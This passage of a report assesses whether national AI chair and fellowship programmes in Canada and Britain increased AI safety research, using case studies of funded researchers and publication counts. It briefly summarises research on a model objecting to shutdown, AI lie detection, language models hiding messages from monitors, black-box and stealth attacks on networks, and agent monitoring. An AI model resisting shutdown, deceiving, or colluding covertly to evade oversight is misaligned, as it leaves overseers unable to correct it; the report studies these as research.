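For example, suppose a model has a single number, its estimate of the average of 2, 4 and 9, and its error on each example is half the squared distance from the estimate. The best estimate is 5, and *H* is 1, so the influence of the 9 is 9 − 5 = 4. Removing the 9 lowers its weight from one third to zero, so the method predicts that the estimate will fall by 4/3, to about 3.7. The true average of 2 and 4 is 3. The predicted fall is too small because removing a third of the data is a large change, but with a million examples the prediction's error would be tiny.

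Neural networks cause further errors in influence function estimates. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng, Lo and colleagues, including Grosse, found that the estimates often disagree with the result of retraining a network without the example. The estimates instead approximate how the network would change if it had to do worse on that example while keeping its other predictions nearly the same. This is still useful for finding the examples that matter most.

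A year later, Grosse, Bae, Anil and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion internal numbers in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). For a model of that size, *H* would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so they used an approximation that treats the layers separately. In one test, they examined an answer in which a model objected to being shut down. The most influential texts for a small model merely shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", while those for the largest model were about related ideas, such as survival and machines with human feelings.

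This suggests that larger models draw on the meaning of their training text, which could help researchers find the source of an unwanted behaviour. However, a text had almost no influence if its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the question and answer. The study covered only the first stage of training, so it would miss behaviour a company introduced later by fine-tuning.

The first of these papers came from Toronto while Grosse held the chair, which may well have supported it. Anthropic supplied the models for the second and employed most of its authors. Grosse still works on Anthropic's alignment team. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse*, the foundation gave him a fellowship in 2024 to work on two further problems: identifying which of a model's properties changed during a stage of training, and estimating the probability of rare behaviour, such as carrying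 out a harmful plan. The chair gave him the freedom to change direction five years before he used that freedom to work on alignment. By then, a company and a foundation were also funding alignment research.

### Bengio

At the same meeting in 2018, Bengio said researchers had "no clue" whether human-level AI was decades or centuries away. He has since said that ChatGPT made him think it could come much sooner. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he went on to lead the International AI Safety Report. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. Private donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy, provided its first funding.

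Bengio is the most prominent safety researcher among the chair holders, but the programme probably had little effect on him. He had spent most of his career in Montreal, had already shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and could have raised money for almost any subject. His change of mind about safety may have mattered more to Canadian safety research than his own chair, because it gave students and colleagues at Mila a famous example to follow.

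### Papernot and Gidel: attacks throughout

Papernot was a security specialist when he won his chair in 2019. During his doctorate, which a Google fellowship supported, he worked on one of the first practical attacks on a model whose inner workings the attacker can't see. He described it with McDaniel, Goodfellow and colleagues in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017). The attacker sends the target a set of images, records its answers and uses them to train a copy. Small changes to an image that fool the copy usually fool the original too. One online service misclassified 84% of the altered images.

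In Toronto his group developed machine unlearning, which removes the effect of chosen data from a trained model. One method splits the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. If someone asks a company to delete their records, the company has to retrain only the model that used them. The group's aim was privacy, which is outside the broad count, although other researchers have since tried to use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge.

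Of the eight, Papernot has said most strongly in public that the programme mattered. When CIFAR renewed his chair, he said that his group's achievements depended on his post at the Vector Institute, which the programme funded, and that Canada would not otherwise have supported his long-term plans adequately. He was thanking a funder on its own website, in Brooks (2025), *New and returning AI talent at CIFAR*, but the claim is plausible for a young professor who had spent the previous year at Google. Without the chair, he would probably have done similar research at Google or an American university.

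Gidel's case is similar, though his background is in game theory and optimisation. In the year he won his chair, he co-wrote a paper that treats attacks on image models as a two-player game. When asked what the chair had paid for, he named a postdoctoral researcher, Quentin Bertrand, with whom he studied what happens to models that train on their own output. The chair clearly paid for that research, most of which is outside the broad count. The only evidence that it paid for his robustness research is that he held it at the time.

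### Clune

CIFAR gave Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia a chair in the same round as Hadfield, and renewed it after he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company working on self-improving AI. Investors valued the company at US$4 billion in its first funding round, according to Hemmadi. Many alignment researchers consider self-improving AI one of the most dangerous things anyone could build, because people might lose the ability to check or correct it.

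The renewal doesn't mean CIFAR favours such work. Clune has also written about its risks, for example in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), with Ecoffet and Lehman. But a programme that selected for safety would at least have asked how Clune's company planned to keep its systems under control, and nothing CIFAR has published suggests that it asked.

### The first grants for safety

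In November 2024 the government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute with $50 million, of which $27 million went to CIFAR for an independent research programme. CIFAR chose two of its chair holders to lead the programme: Papernot and Catherine Régis, a professor of health law in Montreal.

The programme's directors said that it would first study known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, privacy and discrimination, and leave aside the longer-term risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival (Lowey 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). They also wanted to build a community of researchers and argued that people would not adopt AI they considered unsafe.

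In June 2025 CIFAR announced ten one-year grants of $100,000, each able to support up to two postdoctoral researchers. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) lists at least one chair holder on every project.

| Project | Chair holders | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents by finding hidden reasons for their answers | Yoshua Bengio | Narrow |
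| Aligning AI agents through debate | Gillian Hadfield | Narrow |
| Formal rules to limit the risks of AI agents | Sheila McIlraith | Narrow |
| Automated attacks on language models | Gauthier Gidel | Broad only |
| Protecting search and chat systems from planted falsehoods | Jian Tang | Broad only |
| Testing models that combine text, images and other data | Foutse Khomh, Lei Ma | Broad only |
| Keeping programmers in control of AI coding tools | Jackie Cheung | Borderline |
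| Safety systems for automated chemistry laboratories | Alán Aspuru-Guzik | Borderline |
| Privacy and explicit content in image generators | Mijung Park | Outside |
| Detecting foreign disinformation | Matthew Taylor | Outside |

Three of the ten belong in the narrow count despite the decision to leave the topic of extinction for later. Research on controlling AI agents is relevant to both kinds of risk, so that decision excluded less research than it might seem to.

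In November CIFAR added two networks, each funded with $700,000 over two years. One is building a free tool to help courts recognise fake evidence, and the other is studying language models that mistake Nigerian Pidgin for offensive language. A Canadian development agency is partly funding the second. Each network has six members, one of them a chair holder, and neither belongs in the broad count.

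The grants and networks add up to the $2.4 million that Davidson (2026) reports for 2025 in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*. This total is 9% of the programme's budget. The three narrow projects received $300,000, about an eighth of the $2.4 million, and the six that clearly fit the broad count received a quarter. A targeted safety programme can therefore spend most of its money on subjects that alignment researchers would not call safety. Its directors would answer that a forged video in a criminal trial can do serious harm now.

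A $100,000 grant is worth almost as much as one year of a chair, which averaged $114,000 a year in 2026, but the chair lasts five times as long. Several winners were also extending their existing work. Gidel, for instance, planned to adapt attacks on image models to language models. The chemist Aspuru-Guzik may be a better example of a winner who did safety research because of the grant. He already ran automated laboratories, and the grant paid for a device like an aircraft's black box, a digital copy of the laboratory and AI agents to monitor it. He might have built some of this anyway, since an accident would stop his experiments.

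The programme has since brought in more people without chairs. Eight further projects, announced in March 2026, study safety through social science and the humanities. Only two included a chair holder at the time. One of these two, on certifying AI for professional roles, also included Serena Wang of the University of British Columbia, who won a chair two months later.

### Did the grants change what Kong and Jiang study?

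In February 2026 CIFAR funded four projects as part of the British-led Alignment Project. Each received $165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. Three of the grants went to chair holders: Jin and two statisticians at the University of Alberta, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang.

Kong is studying whether further training on a small number of examples can reliably correct a model that has begun to cheat or deceive after its release. He also wants to know whether such corrections are trustworthy enough to serve as a safety mechanism, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). A negative answer would be valuable because companies routinely respond to bad behaviour with more training.

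Jiang is working on failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a model passes *n* random tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in a million answers would therefore take about three million tests. Statisticians who study rare events, such as floods, save effort by sampling the dangerous cases more often and correcting for this afterwards. If one real question in 1,000 is risky, 3,000 tests on risky questions without a failure give the same assurance as three million ordinary ones, provided that the other 999 questions never cause failures. This is hard to check with language models, because harmless-looking questions can also cause failures.

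Both researchers had published on related subjects. Kong worked with Sun, Zhao and Jui on *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations* (2023), which is about programs that learn from unreliable sensors. Kong and Jiang both worked on *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* (2022), which presents a way to reduce gender bias in language processing, and on a paper about measuring privacy the same year. The broad count includes the robustness paper but not the other two. Much of their other research is in general and medical statistics.

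Alignment therefore looks like a new application of methods they already knew. Kong had held his chair for more than three years by then, so the chair alone did not lead him to work on alignment, though it may have paid for students who could help him take up the topic. The grant is the more likely cause. But they had to propose the projects before they received any money, so they must have been interested already, and the funding lasts only one year. If they keep publishing on alignment after the money runs out, that would suggest the grants had a lasting effect on their research.

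### How many chair holders work on safety

CIFAR's July 2026 list of chair holders includes names and institutions but not research subjects. Based on individual biographies, project descriptions and publications, at least eight of the 143 holders (6%) work on subjects in the narrow count. Bengio, Duvenaud, Grosse and Krueger work mainly on these subjects, while Jin, Jiang, Kong and McIlraith do so in part.

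The broad count adds at least seven more:

- Papernot, Gidel and Khomh, for the research described above;
- Christian Gagné, who plans to study how models can explain their decisions in a form that people and machines can check;
- Mo Chen, who has worked on proving that robots and drones will avoid collisions;
- Mathias Lécuyer, who developed a method of guaranteeing robustness before he won his chair in 2026;
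- Tim Rudner, another 2026 appointment, who works on making models reliable and has written introductions to AI safety.

This brings the total to 15 chair holders, or 10%. The true number is almost certainly higher, because most of the other holders have published dozens of papers that nobody has classified.

A complete set of appointments gives a fairer estimate than a search for known names. CIFAR announced 29 new and renewed chairs in July, October and December 2025, though it described the research of only about 18 of the holders. Three of the 29 (10%) fit the narrow count, namely Krueger, Jin and McIlraith. Adding Papernot, Gidel, Gagné and Chen brings the broad count to seven, or 24%. Including Evan Shelhamer, who studies how models can adapt to changing conditions, would make it eight. If the same shares held for all 143 chair holders, about 15 would do some work that fits the narrow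 count, and about 35 to 40 would do some that fits the broad one.

That may be too high, because the large group appointed in May 2026 includes many people from other fields. But some of the holders whose research CIFAR did not describe may work on safety, and biographies can be years out of date. According to CIFAR's *David Duvenaud*, he works on catastrophic risks, but the publications listed there stop in 2022 and none are on that subject. A reasonable guess is that 6% to 10% of the holders do some safety research under the narrow definition and 10% to 25% do under the broad one.

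The share of Canadian chair holders who did at least some safety research is thus no higher than among the Humboldt Professors for AI or the first chairs in Toulouse, where it was about a quarter. Canada stands out only in the number who work mainly on alignment, though that difference could be chance. If 4 in 143 professors work mainly on alignment, a group of 19 would contain about 0.5 such professors on average.

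## Britain: Turing AI Fellowships followed by grants for alignment

Britain's Turing AI Fellowships, which began in 2019, let researchers propose their own subjects. Five of the 30 fellows work mainly on safety in the broad sense, but none won the fellowship for an alignment project. In July 2025 the government's AI Security Institute opened a fund solely for alignment research, and less than seven months later it announced grants for 60 projects.

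### Thirty fellows in three tiers

The government announced £46 million for the fellowships in its 2018 budget, according to UKRI's *New Turing AI fellows to deliver world class AI research*. UKRI is the national research funding body. The UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* lists three tiers:

- five fellowships from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, in 2019;
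- 15 Acceleration Fellowships for mid-career researchers, in November 2020;
- ten World-Leading Researcher Fellowships, of which five went out in 2021, two in 2023 and three in 2024.

A further £20 million funded the last five. The two budgets total £66 million, an average of £2.2 million per fellow. The top tier is worth much more, and fellows in the third round could receive £3 million to £5 million each over up to five years, according to UKRI's *Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellowships* (2022).

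That round was open to anyone working on the theory of AI or on AI combined with another discipline, which covers almost everyone in the field. But the government expected all Acceleration Fellowships to embed "safe, ethical and responsible AI technologies at all stages of research". No national chair programme in Canada, France or Germany seems to have asked this of every holder. The condition is still weak, because a fellow who uses AI to study cancer can meet it by handling patient records carefully.

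The government justified the extra £20 million by the "success" of the first five World-Leading fellows. Rishi Sunak announced the money as Chancellor, a post he left in July 2022, when those fellowships were less than a year old. The fellows' research had barely started, so the success can only have been in recruiting or keeping them.

### Which fellows work on safety

The government publishes each fellow's project title and research areas. Eight of the 30 fit the broad count at least in part.

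| Fellow | University | Year | Project | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | Oxford | 2019 | Safe and robust AI through public challenges | Main subject |
| Adrian Weller | Cambridge | 2020 | Trustworthy machine learning | Main subject |
| Ivan Tyukin | King's College London | 2020 | Adaptive, robust and resilient AI | Main subject |
| Zoubin Ghahramani | Cambridge | 2021 | Robust, data-driven AI | Main subject |
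| Philip Torr | Oxford | 2021 | Robust, efficient and trustworthy learning | Main subject |
| Raul Santos-Rodriguez | Bristol | 2020 | Labelling data, including explainability | Part of the work |
| José Miguel Hernández-Lobato | Cambridge | 2020 | Designing molecules, including robustness | Part of the work |
| Anna Scaife | Manchester | 2019 | Astrophysics, including uncertainty estimates | Part of the work |

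A keyword search would have given a higher number. Michael Wooldridge's project at Oxford has "robust" in its title and "model verification" among its areas, but its models are simulations of many interacting agents, such as buyers and sellers in a market. Alison Noble, who works on ultrasound scans, lists "trustworthy AI", which is too vague to count.

Five of the 30 fellows is 17% and eight is 27%, close to the 16% and 26% for the Humboldt Professorships for AI. The match is partly luck, since reclassifying one borderline fellow would change the British figure by three percentage points.

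All five of the main safety fellows won their awards by 2021. The five later winners work on drugs and food, ultrasound, robots in the arts, assistive robots, and data with unusual geometry. The lack of safety researchers among them is surprising, given that Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023, between the last two rounds, but it could be chance. If each award had a one-in-five chance of going to a safety researcher, as in the earlier rounds, there would be a 33% chance that all five went to other people.

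### Yarin Gal: finding out when a model is guessing

Gal had been working on his subject for years when he won his fellowship. He and Ghahramani, who later became a fellow too, published *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* in 2016. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a neural network so that it doesn't rely too much on any of them. Gal and Ghahramani showed that if dropout is left on after training and the network is given the same input many times, the spread of its outputs indicates how uncertain it is.

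A follow-up paper with Islam in 2017 used this to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a network has to decide whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. If every run gives a 50% chance of each, the photograph is probably blurred, and more training won't help. If half the runs give 99% for cat and the other half 99% for dog, the average is also 50%, but the network has probably never seen an animal like this. The difference is

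*H*(average of *p*) − average of *H*(*p*),

where *p* is the list of probabilities from one run and *H*, the entropy, measures how spread out they are. With two possible answers, it ranges from 0 to 1 bit. For the blurred photograph the result is 1 − 1 = 0, and for the unfamiliar animal it is about 1 − 0.08 = 0.92.

Gal's fellowship project was to spread such methods through public challenges, and in 2021 he helped to organise one called Shifts, on weather forecasting, translation and predicting the movements of vehicles. The entrants' models had to cope with data unlike their training data and indicate which of their predictions were unreliable.

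He then applied the idea to language models. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal ask a model the same question several times. They use a second model to group the answers by meaning, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ only in wording, and then calculate the entropy of the groups. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, it is about 1.5 bits, and the model is probably making something up.

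Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Given a correct and an incorrect answer, the method assigned higher uncertainty to the incorrect one 79% of the time on average, compared with 69% for entropy calculated without grouping. It can't detect a wrong answer that a model gives every time, whether because the model's training data were wrong or because it has learned to deceive.

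Gal has also studied deception with Pacchiardi, Chan, Mindermann and others. In *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), they asked language models a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie. A simple statistical model could often detect from the answers whether the language model had just lied. It also worked on language models it had not been trained on.

The paper on hallucinations acknowledges Gal's Turing AI Fellowship, so the award helped pay for it. The paper might have been written anyway, since Gal was already at Oxford and applying his uncertainty methods to language models was an obvious next step once those models became popular. The fellowship probably gave him more time and freedom to do this work. In 2023 he became a research director at the government taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute.

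### Philip Torr: from images to AI agents

Torr's fellowship is worth £3,063,356, according to the University of Oxford's *Turing AI Fellowships*. Over five years, that is roughly ten times the value of the average Canadian chair of 2026. He proposed a new centre to make deep learning robust, reliable and efficient. Oxford agreed to support a lecturer to take over his teaching, which should have given him more time for research.

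Torr's robustness research started well before the award in 2021. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2018), Bunel, Turkaslan, Torr and colleagues compared programs that try to prove a network's answer can't change within a given range of inputs. They found that several apparently different programs were all versions of branch and bound, which works like this:

1. Take the lead of the right answer over the closest wrong one, and calculate a number that the lead can't fall below anywhere in the range.
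2. If that number is positive, the answer is safe throughout the range.
3. If it is negative, the network may still be safe, because the calculation is cautious. Split the range in two and repeat the calculation for each half, where it will usually be more precise.
4. Stop when every piece is safe or when a piece contains an input that the network gets wrong.

Suppose the first calculation gives −0.3. Splitting the range gives 0.1 and −0.05, and splitting the second half again gives 0.08 and 0.02. All three pieces have positive results, so the proof is complete. But the number of pieces can double with each round of splitting, so thirty rounds could produce more than a billion. Bunel and colleagues made the search about 100 times faster by combining the best features of existing programs.

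Torr's later robustness work fits the proposal closely. A standard defence is to attack each image during training and teach the network the right answer. Using a single attack step saves time, but the network may learn to resist only that step and fail against stronger attacks. In *Make Some Noise* (2022), de Jorge, Bibi, Volpi, Torr and colleagues largely avoided this failure by adding more random noise to the image before the attack. Their method did at least as well as the best earlier one and was three times as fast.

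Some of Torr's later work falls within the narrow count. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), by Motwani, Baranchuk, Strohmeier and colleagues, including Torr, tested whether language models could hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text. A person monitoring AI agents by reading what they write would miss such messages. Most models were poor at hiding them, but GPT-4 was noticeably better than earlier models. Torr's fellowship for making image networks robust would not have prevented this work, because the proposal was broad enough to cover it. But language models had also become an obvious subject for anyone in his field.

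Torr also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) with Bengio, Krueger and others, which called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. If the share of fellowships reflects the share of funding, the Turing AI Fellowships fell short of a third, even counting every fellow whose work is only partly on safety.

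### Weller and Tyukin

Weller proposed new theory and practical methods for fairness, interpretability and robustness, with applications in criminal justice and healthcare, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge machine learning experts announced as Turing AI Fellows*. He had already published on all of these topics except perhaps healthcare. Ten months before his award, Bhatt, Xiang, Sharma, Weller and colleagues published *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, for which they interviewed people at organisations that used explanation methods. Most of these organisations used the methods to help their own engineers find faults, rather than to explain decisions to the people affected.

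An example from after the award is *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), by Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, including Weller. Their models first identify concepts that a person can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and use these to predict the species. If the model gets the colour wrong, a person can correct it, and the model then recalculates its answer. Earlier models of this kind often lost accuracy because they represented each concept with a single number, which left out too much information. The new models use a list of numbers for each concept.

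Weller, Krueger and 20 others wrote *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), which is in the narrow count. At least three of the 30 fellows (10%), Weller, Gal and Torr, have done some research in that count, all of it published in 2023 or later. The estimate for Canadian chair holders was 6% to 10%.

The public summary of the mathematician Tyukin's Turing AI Fellowship, a UKRI grant, warns of "huge risks" from the unregulated use of uncertified AI. Months before the award, he, Higham and Gorban had described a "stealth attack", in which someone with access to a network alters it slightly so that it gives a chosen answer to a specific input, without the owner noticing the change in the usual tests.

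A network turns each image into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. The attack relies on the angles between these arrows. In two dimensions, random arrows often point in roughly the same direction, but in 10,000 dimensions, two random arrows are almost always close to a right angle. An attacker can therefore add a unit that responds only to arrows close to one they have chosen, and be fairly sure that none of the owner's test images will set it off, even without having seen them. Real images aren't random, so the attack is harder than this suggests. But the research shows that passing a test is weak evidence of safety if someone may have tampered with the model.

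### The Alignment Project

*UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, by the news site Transformer, describes a fund with government and private backers, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business. The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Some of the money therefore comes from companies whose models create much of the need for alignment research.

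Researchers could ask for £50,000 to £1 million. The £27 million averages £450,000 for each of the 60 projects, and Torr's fellowship alone would pay for nearly seven grants of that size. The institute also offers computing time and advice from its own alignment researchers. The computing time could matter as much as the money to a statistician who has never trained a large model.

The organisers of The Alignment Project wanted to do more than expand existing alignment research. They write in its research agenda that they chose areas they think the safety community "currently underrates". France's AI research programme did the opposite by requiring each topic to already have enough researchers working on it.

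Two of the three projects the institute describes come from outside AI. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying rules and incentives for AI systems. One question is what a system should remember. Unlike a human negotiator, an AI negotiator can be designed to forget a customer's highest offer.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method from physics. Ordinary training is like a ball rolling downhill until friction stops it, and nobody can predict which hollow it will end up in. Their method removes the friction, so the ball keeps moving, but physicists can calculate how likely it is to be in each place. Silverstein and Ganguli hope to use this to steer training towards aligned models, but they have not yet shown that the method works at a useful scale or that anyone can tell which hollows correspond to aligned models.

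### How many recipients were new to alignment

Public descriptions of nine of the 60 projects give a first impression. Two of these descriptions come from Stanford University's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

| Researchers | Usual field | AI chair | New to alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero, founded by Yoshua Bengio | AI safety | Yes | No |
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris | Economics | No | Apparently |
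| Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli | Physics | No | Apparently |
| Ben Van Roy | Reinforcement learning | No | Partly |
| John Duchi, Ramesh Johari, Ben Van Roy | Statistics, operations research | No | Mostly |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping | AI security | No | No |
| Zhijing Jin | Language processing | Yes | Partly |
| Linglong Kong | Statistics | Yes | Apparently |
| Bei Jiang | Statistics | Yes | Apparently |

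About five of the nine projects brought in people who had done little or no work on alignment. The true share could be quite different, because the institute chose its three examples to show the fund's range. Van Roy's own project fits the narrow count very closely, because he plans to model mathematically how training can produce an AI system that poses a catastrophic risk.

Four of the nine involve someone with a state-funded AI chair. All four are from Canada, where CIFAR paid for the national recipients. Amii (2026) describes the fourth Canadian recipient as also holding a chair, which would bring the total to at least five of 60. Those researchers had both kinds of public support, so it will be hard to tell which led to their alignment papers.

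Bengio is also on the fund's expert advisory board, and his organisation received a grant. The institute says that expert reviewers and a separate board judged the full proposals, so he may have had no say in the decision. But alignment is a small field, and a fund that wants its best-known researchers as both advisers and applicants will often face possible conflicts of interest.

### Speed and selectivity

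The Alignment Project chose its projects much faster than UKRI chose its fellows. UKRI opened the third round for World-Leading Researchers in April 2023 and held a first selection panel that October, but the government dates the awards to October 2024, 18 months after the round opened. A proposal on language model safety written in the summer of 2023 would have been about GPT-4, and several better models came out before its author could have started work.

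The institute's smaller Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, aims to be faster still. The timetable in the AI Security Institute's *Grants* adds up to eight to ten weeks from application to decision, for grants of up to £200,000. Applicants must also propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The chair programmes had no such additionality requirement, though the institute has little more than applicants' own statements to judge whether their research meets it.

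The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or at most 7.5%. France funded 25% of the applications for its individual chairs, and Toulouse funded more than a third of those for its second set of chairs. The government's list of Turing AI Fellows doesn't include the number of applicants, so there is no rate for the British fellowships to compare with the French ones.

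A low success rate doesn't prove that the winners were better, because a worldwide call attracts more hopeless applications than a competition for professors backed by a university. The institute made most of its rejections at the first stage. Its staff then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans, and more than half of those projects won funding.

The number of applications is a better measure of demand. The Humboldt Foundation could not fill a third of its places for AI professors, while the Alignment Project turned away more than 740 proposals. Some applicants were no doubt relabelling their usual work. But with enough money, the institute could have more than doubled the number of projects it funded, even if only one in ten of the rejected proposals was worth funding. This is good evidence that researchers will propose work on alignment when someone offers to pay for it,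 and that lack of interest was not the main reason so few chairs went to the subject.

The two schemes also have different selection criteria. The fellowships are awarded on a person's record, and in the latest round, the Turing AI Global Fellowships, UKRI asks for "a high or rising international standing in AI". Applicants must have been based abroad for at least two years. Their British host needs at least £25 million of active AI research funding, according to the UK government's *Turing AI Global Fellowships*. A small university with a good alignment group therefore could not use the scheme to recruit another specialist. Alignment Project proposals were judged on their relevance to alignment as well as the team's abilities, so an economist with a good idea had a reasonable chance.

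Fellows, however, get more time than the Alignment Project's grant holders, some of whom are funded for only a year or two. Newcomers may need most of that to learn the field, and will then have to find more money or return to their old subjects. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute promised to open a second round of grants that summer. In an undated notice on the project's website, it now calls a similar programme in 2026 "unlikely", though it still expects to offer other academic grants.

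## What publication data can show about the programmes' effect

Publication counts show no clear effect of AI chairs on safety research. Between 2019 and 2024, the yearly number of AI safety papers more than doubled in Canada, France, Germany and Britain, but also in Australia, Italy and Japan, which seem to have had no national chair programme of similar size. Comparing chair holders with similar professors who had no chair would be a better test, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

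### Safety papers by country

The most complete national figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of a research centre at Georgetown University. ETO's *AI safety* gives, for each country, the number of safety papers with at least one author at an organisation there. ETO also publishes figures for all AI research, so readers can calculate safety's share.

| Country | National AI chairs | Safety papers, 2019–2024 | Share of AI papers | Growth in safety papers | Growth in all AI papers |
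|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes | 2,588 | 3.9% | 139% | 43% |
| Britain | Yes | 2,471 | 3.2% | 119% | 48% |
| Canada | Yes | 1,486 | 3.4% | 137% | 43% |
| France | Yes | 1,159 | 2.9% | 109% | 11% |
| United States | No | 11,829 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% |
| Australia | No | 1,186 | – | 177% | – |
| Italy | No | 1,047 | 2.5% | 176% | 70% |
| Japan | No | 931 | 1.6% | 130% | 14% |

Safety papers grew faster in Australia and Italy than in any of the four countries with chairs. Part of this growth reflects the growth of AI research. In Germany, the number of safety papers rose to 2.39 times its 2019 level and the number of AI papers to 1.43 times, so safety's share of AI papers rose by 67% (2.39 ÷ 1.43 = 1.67). The share rose by 48% in Britain, 66% in Canada and 88% in France. In countries without chairs, it rose by 23% in the United States, 62% in Italy and 102% in Japan, which puts the countries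 with chairs in the middle.

The countries that funded chairs have higher shares than Italy and Japan, but the United States has the highest share. The chairs may not explain the difference, since governments may have been more willing to fund them where AI research was already strong.

Even a successful programme would probably be hard to detect in national totals. Suppose that 15 of Germany's 150 AI professors work on safety, that each publishes six safety papers a year, and that a third of those papers would not otherwise exist. The programme would then add 30 papers a year, or 7% of Germany's average of about 430. That effect is small compared with the difference in growth between Italy and Japan, which was 46 percentage points even though neither country had such a programme.

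### How a paper comes to count as safety research

ETO counts research on making AI systems work as intended in real use, with few harmful side effects. Its definition, which it calls "broad by design", covers robustness, explanation, alignment, monitoring, testing, bias and some research on how people and AI systems work together. It leaves out most work on privacy. ETO's count is somewhat wider than the broad count.

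ETO trained a program to identify safety research among nearly two million AI papers. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff first read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and labelled each one as safety research or not. Other researchers at the centre independently labelled 256 of these papers, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rules, mostly about keywords, venues and dates, and used them to train the program.

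In a test, 73.1% of the papers that the classifier marked as safety research were safety research, and it found 79.8% of the safety papers. If these rates hold for Canada, about 1,090 of the 1,486 papers it marked there are about safety, and it missed about 275 others. The true total would then be about 1,360, close to the classifier's count. But the rates could be worse outside the test, because some of the test papers came from safety conferences and workshops, where safety research is easier to find.

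Such errors matter most for growth rates. If a researcher published on "distribution shift" in 2019 and called the same work "AI safety" in 2024, a program that relies partly on keywords might count only the later paper.

ETO has also changed its data on authors' employers. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported that 30% of about 45,000 safety papers from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 13,500, had authors at American organisations. The newer figure for 2019 to 2024 is 11,829, although the later period should contain more papers. Combining the two releases would therefore show a fall in American safety research that probably did not happen.

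### Conference papers by year

Counts of conference papers track the yearly trend, but most don't divide the papers by country. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers the 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). A language model sorted the papers into categories based on their titles and abstracts. The safety category centres on advanced AI but includes interpretability and resistance to attack, so it is wider than the narrow count.

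Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses keywords to count papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences, including the same three. The count covers fairness and privacy as well as safety and explanation.

| Year | Safety papers, three conferences | Share of accepted papers | Responsible AI papers, six conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 329 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 489 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 644 |
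| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 696 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 992 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 1,278 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,521 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | – |

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found a similar rise in the safety share, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. They also used language models, but covered ten conferences, including some on language processing and ethics.

Stanford HAI, by contrast, puts responsible AI at about 8% of papers at the general conferences and describes that share as flat since 2019. The two results can't both be entirely right. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2025, 8% would be about 950 papers, including those on fairness and privacy, but the language model counted 744 on safety alone. Either the keywords missed many papers or the language model counted too many, so whether the data show a boom depends on the method.

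According to Stanford HAI, British authors contributed to 103 papers in 2025, Australians to 84, Germans to 68 and Canadians to 54. France was outside the top ten, so its figure was at most 29, the number for tenth-placed Italy. Australia has no large chair programme but contributed to more papers than Germany, which has about three times as many people. However, the American figure halved from 788 to 394 in one year while the worldwide total grew by 19%. A change that large suggests a problem in the data, so the ranking of the smaller countries may not be reliable either.

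### Language models, companies and donors

The share of safety papers at the three conferences almost tripled between 2023 and 2024, but the number of AI chairs did not jump in that period. Canada, for instance, added only eight. ChatGPT is the more obvious cause, since its release in late 2022 gave researchers everywhere a new kind of system to study. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that research on large language models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024. A professor who already worked on language processing could move into safety by studying why a chatbot had given someone instructions for making a weapon.

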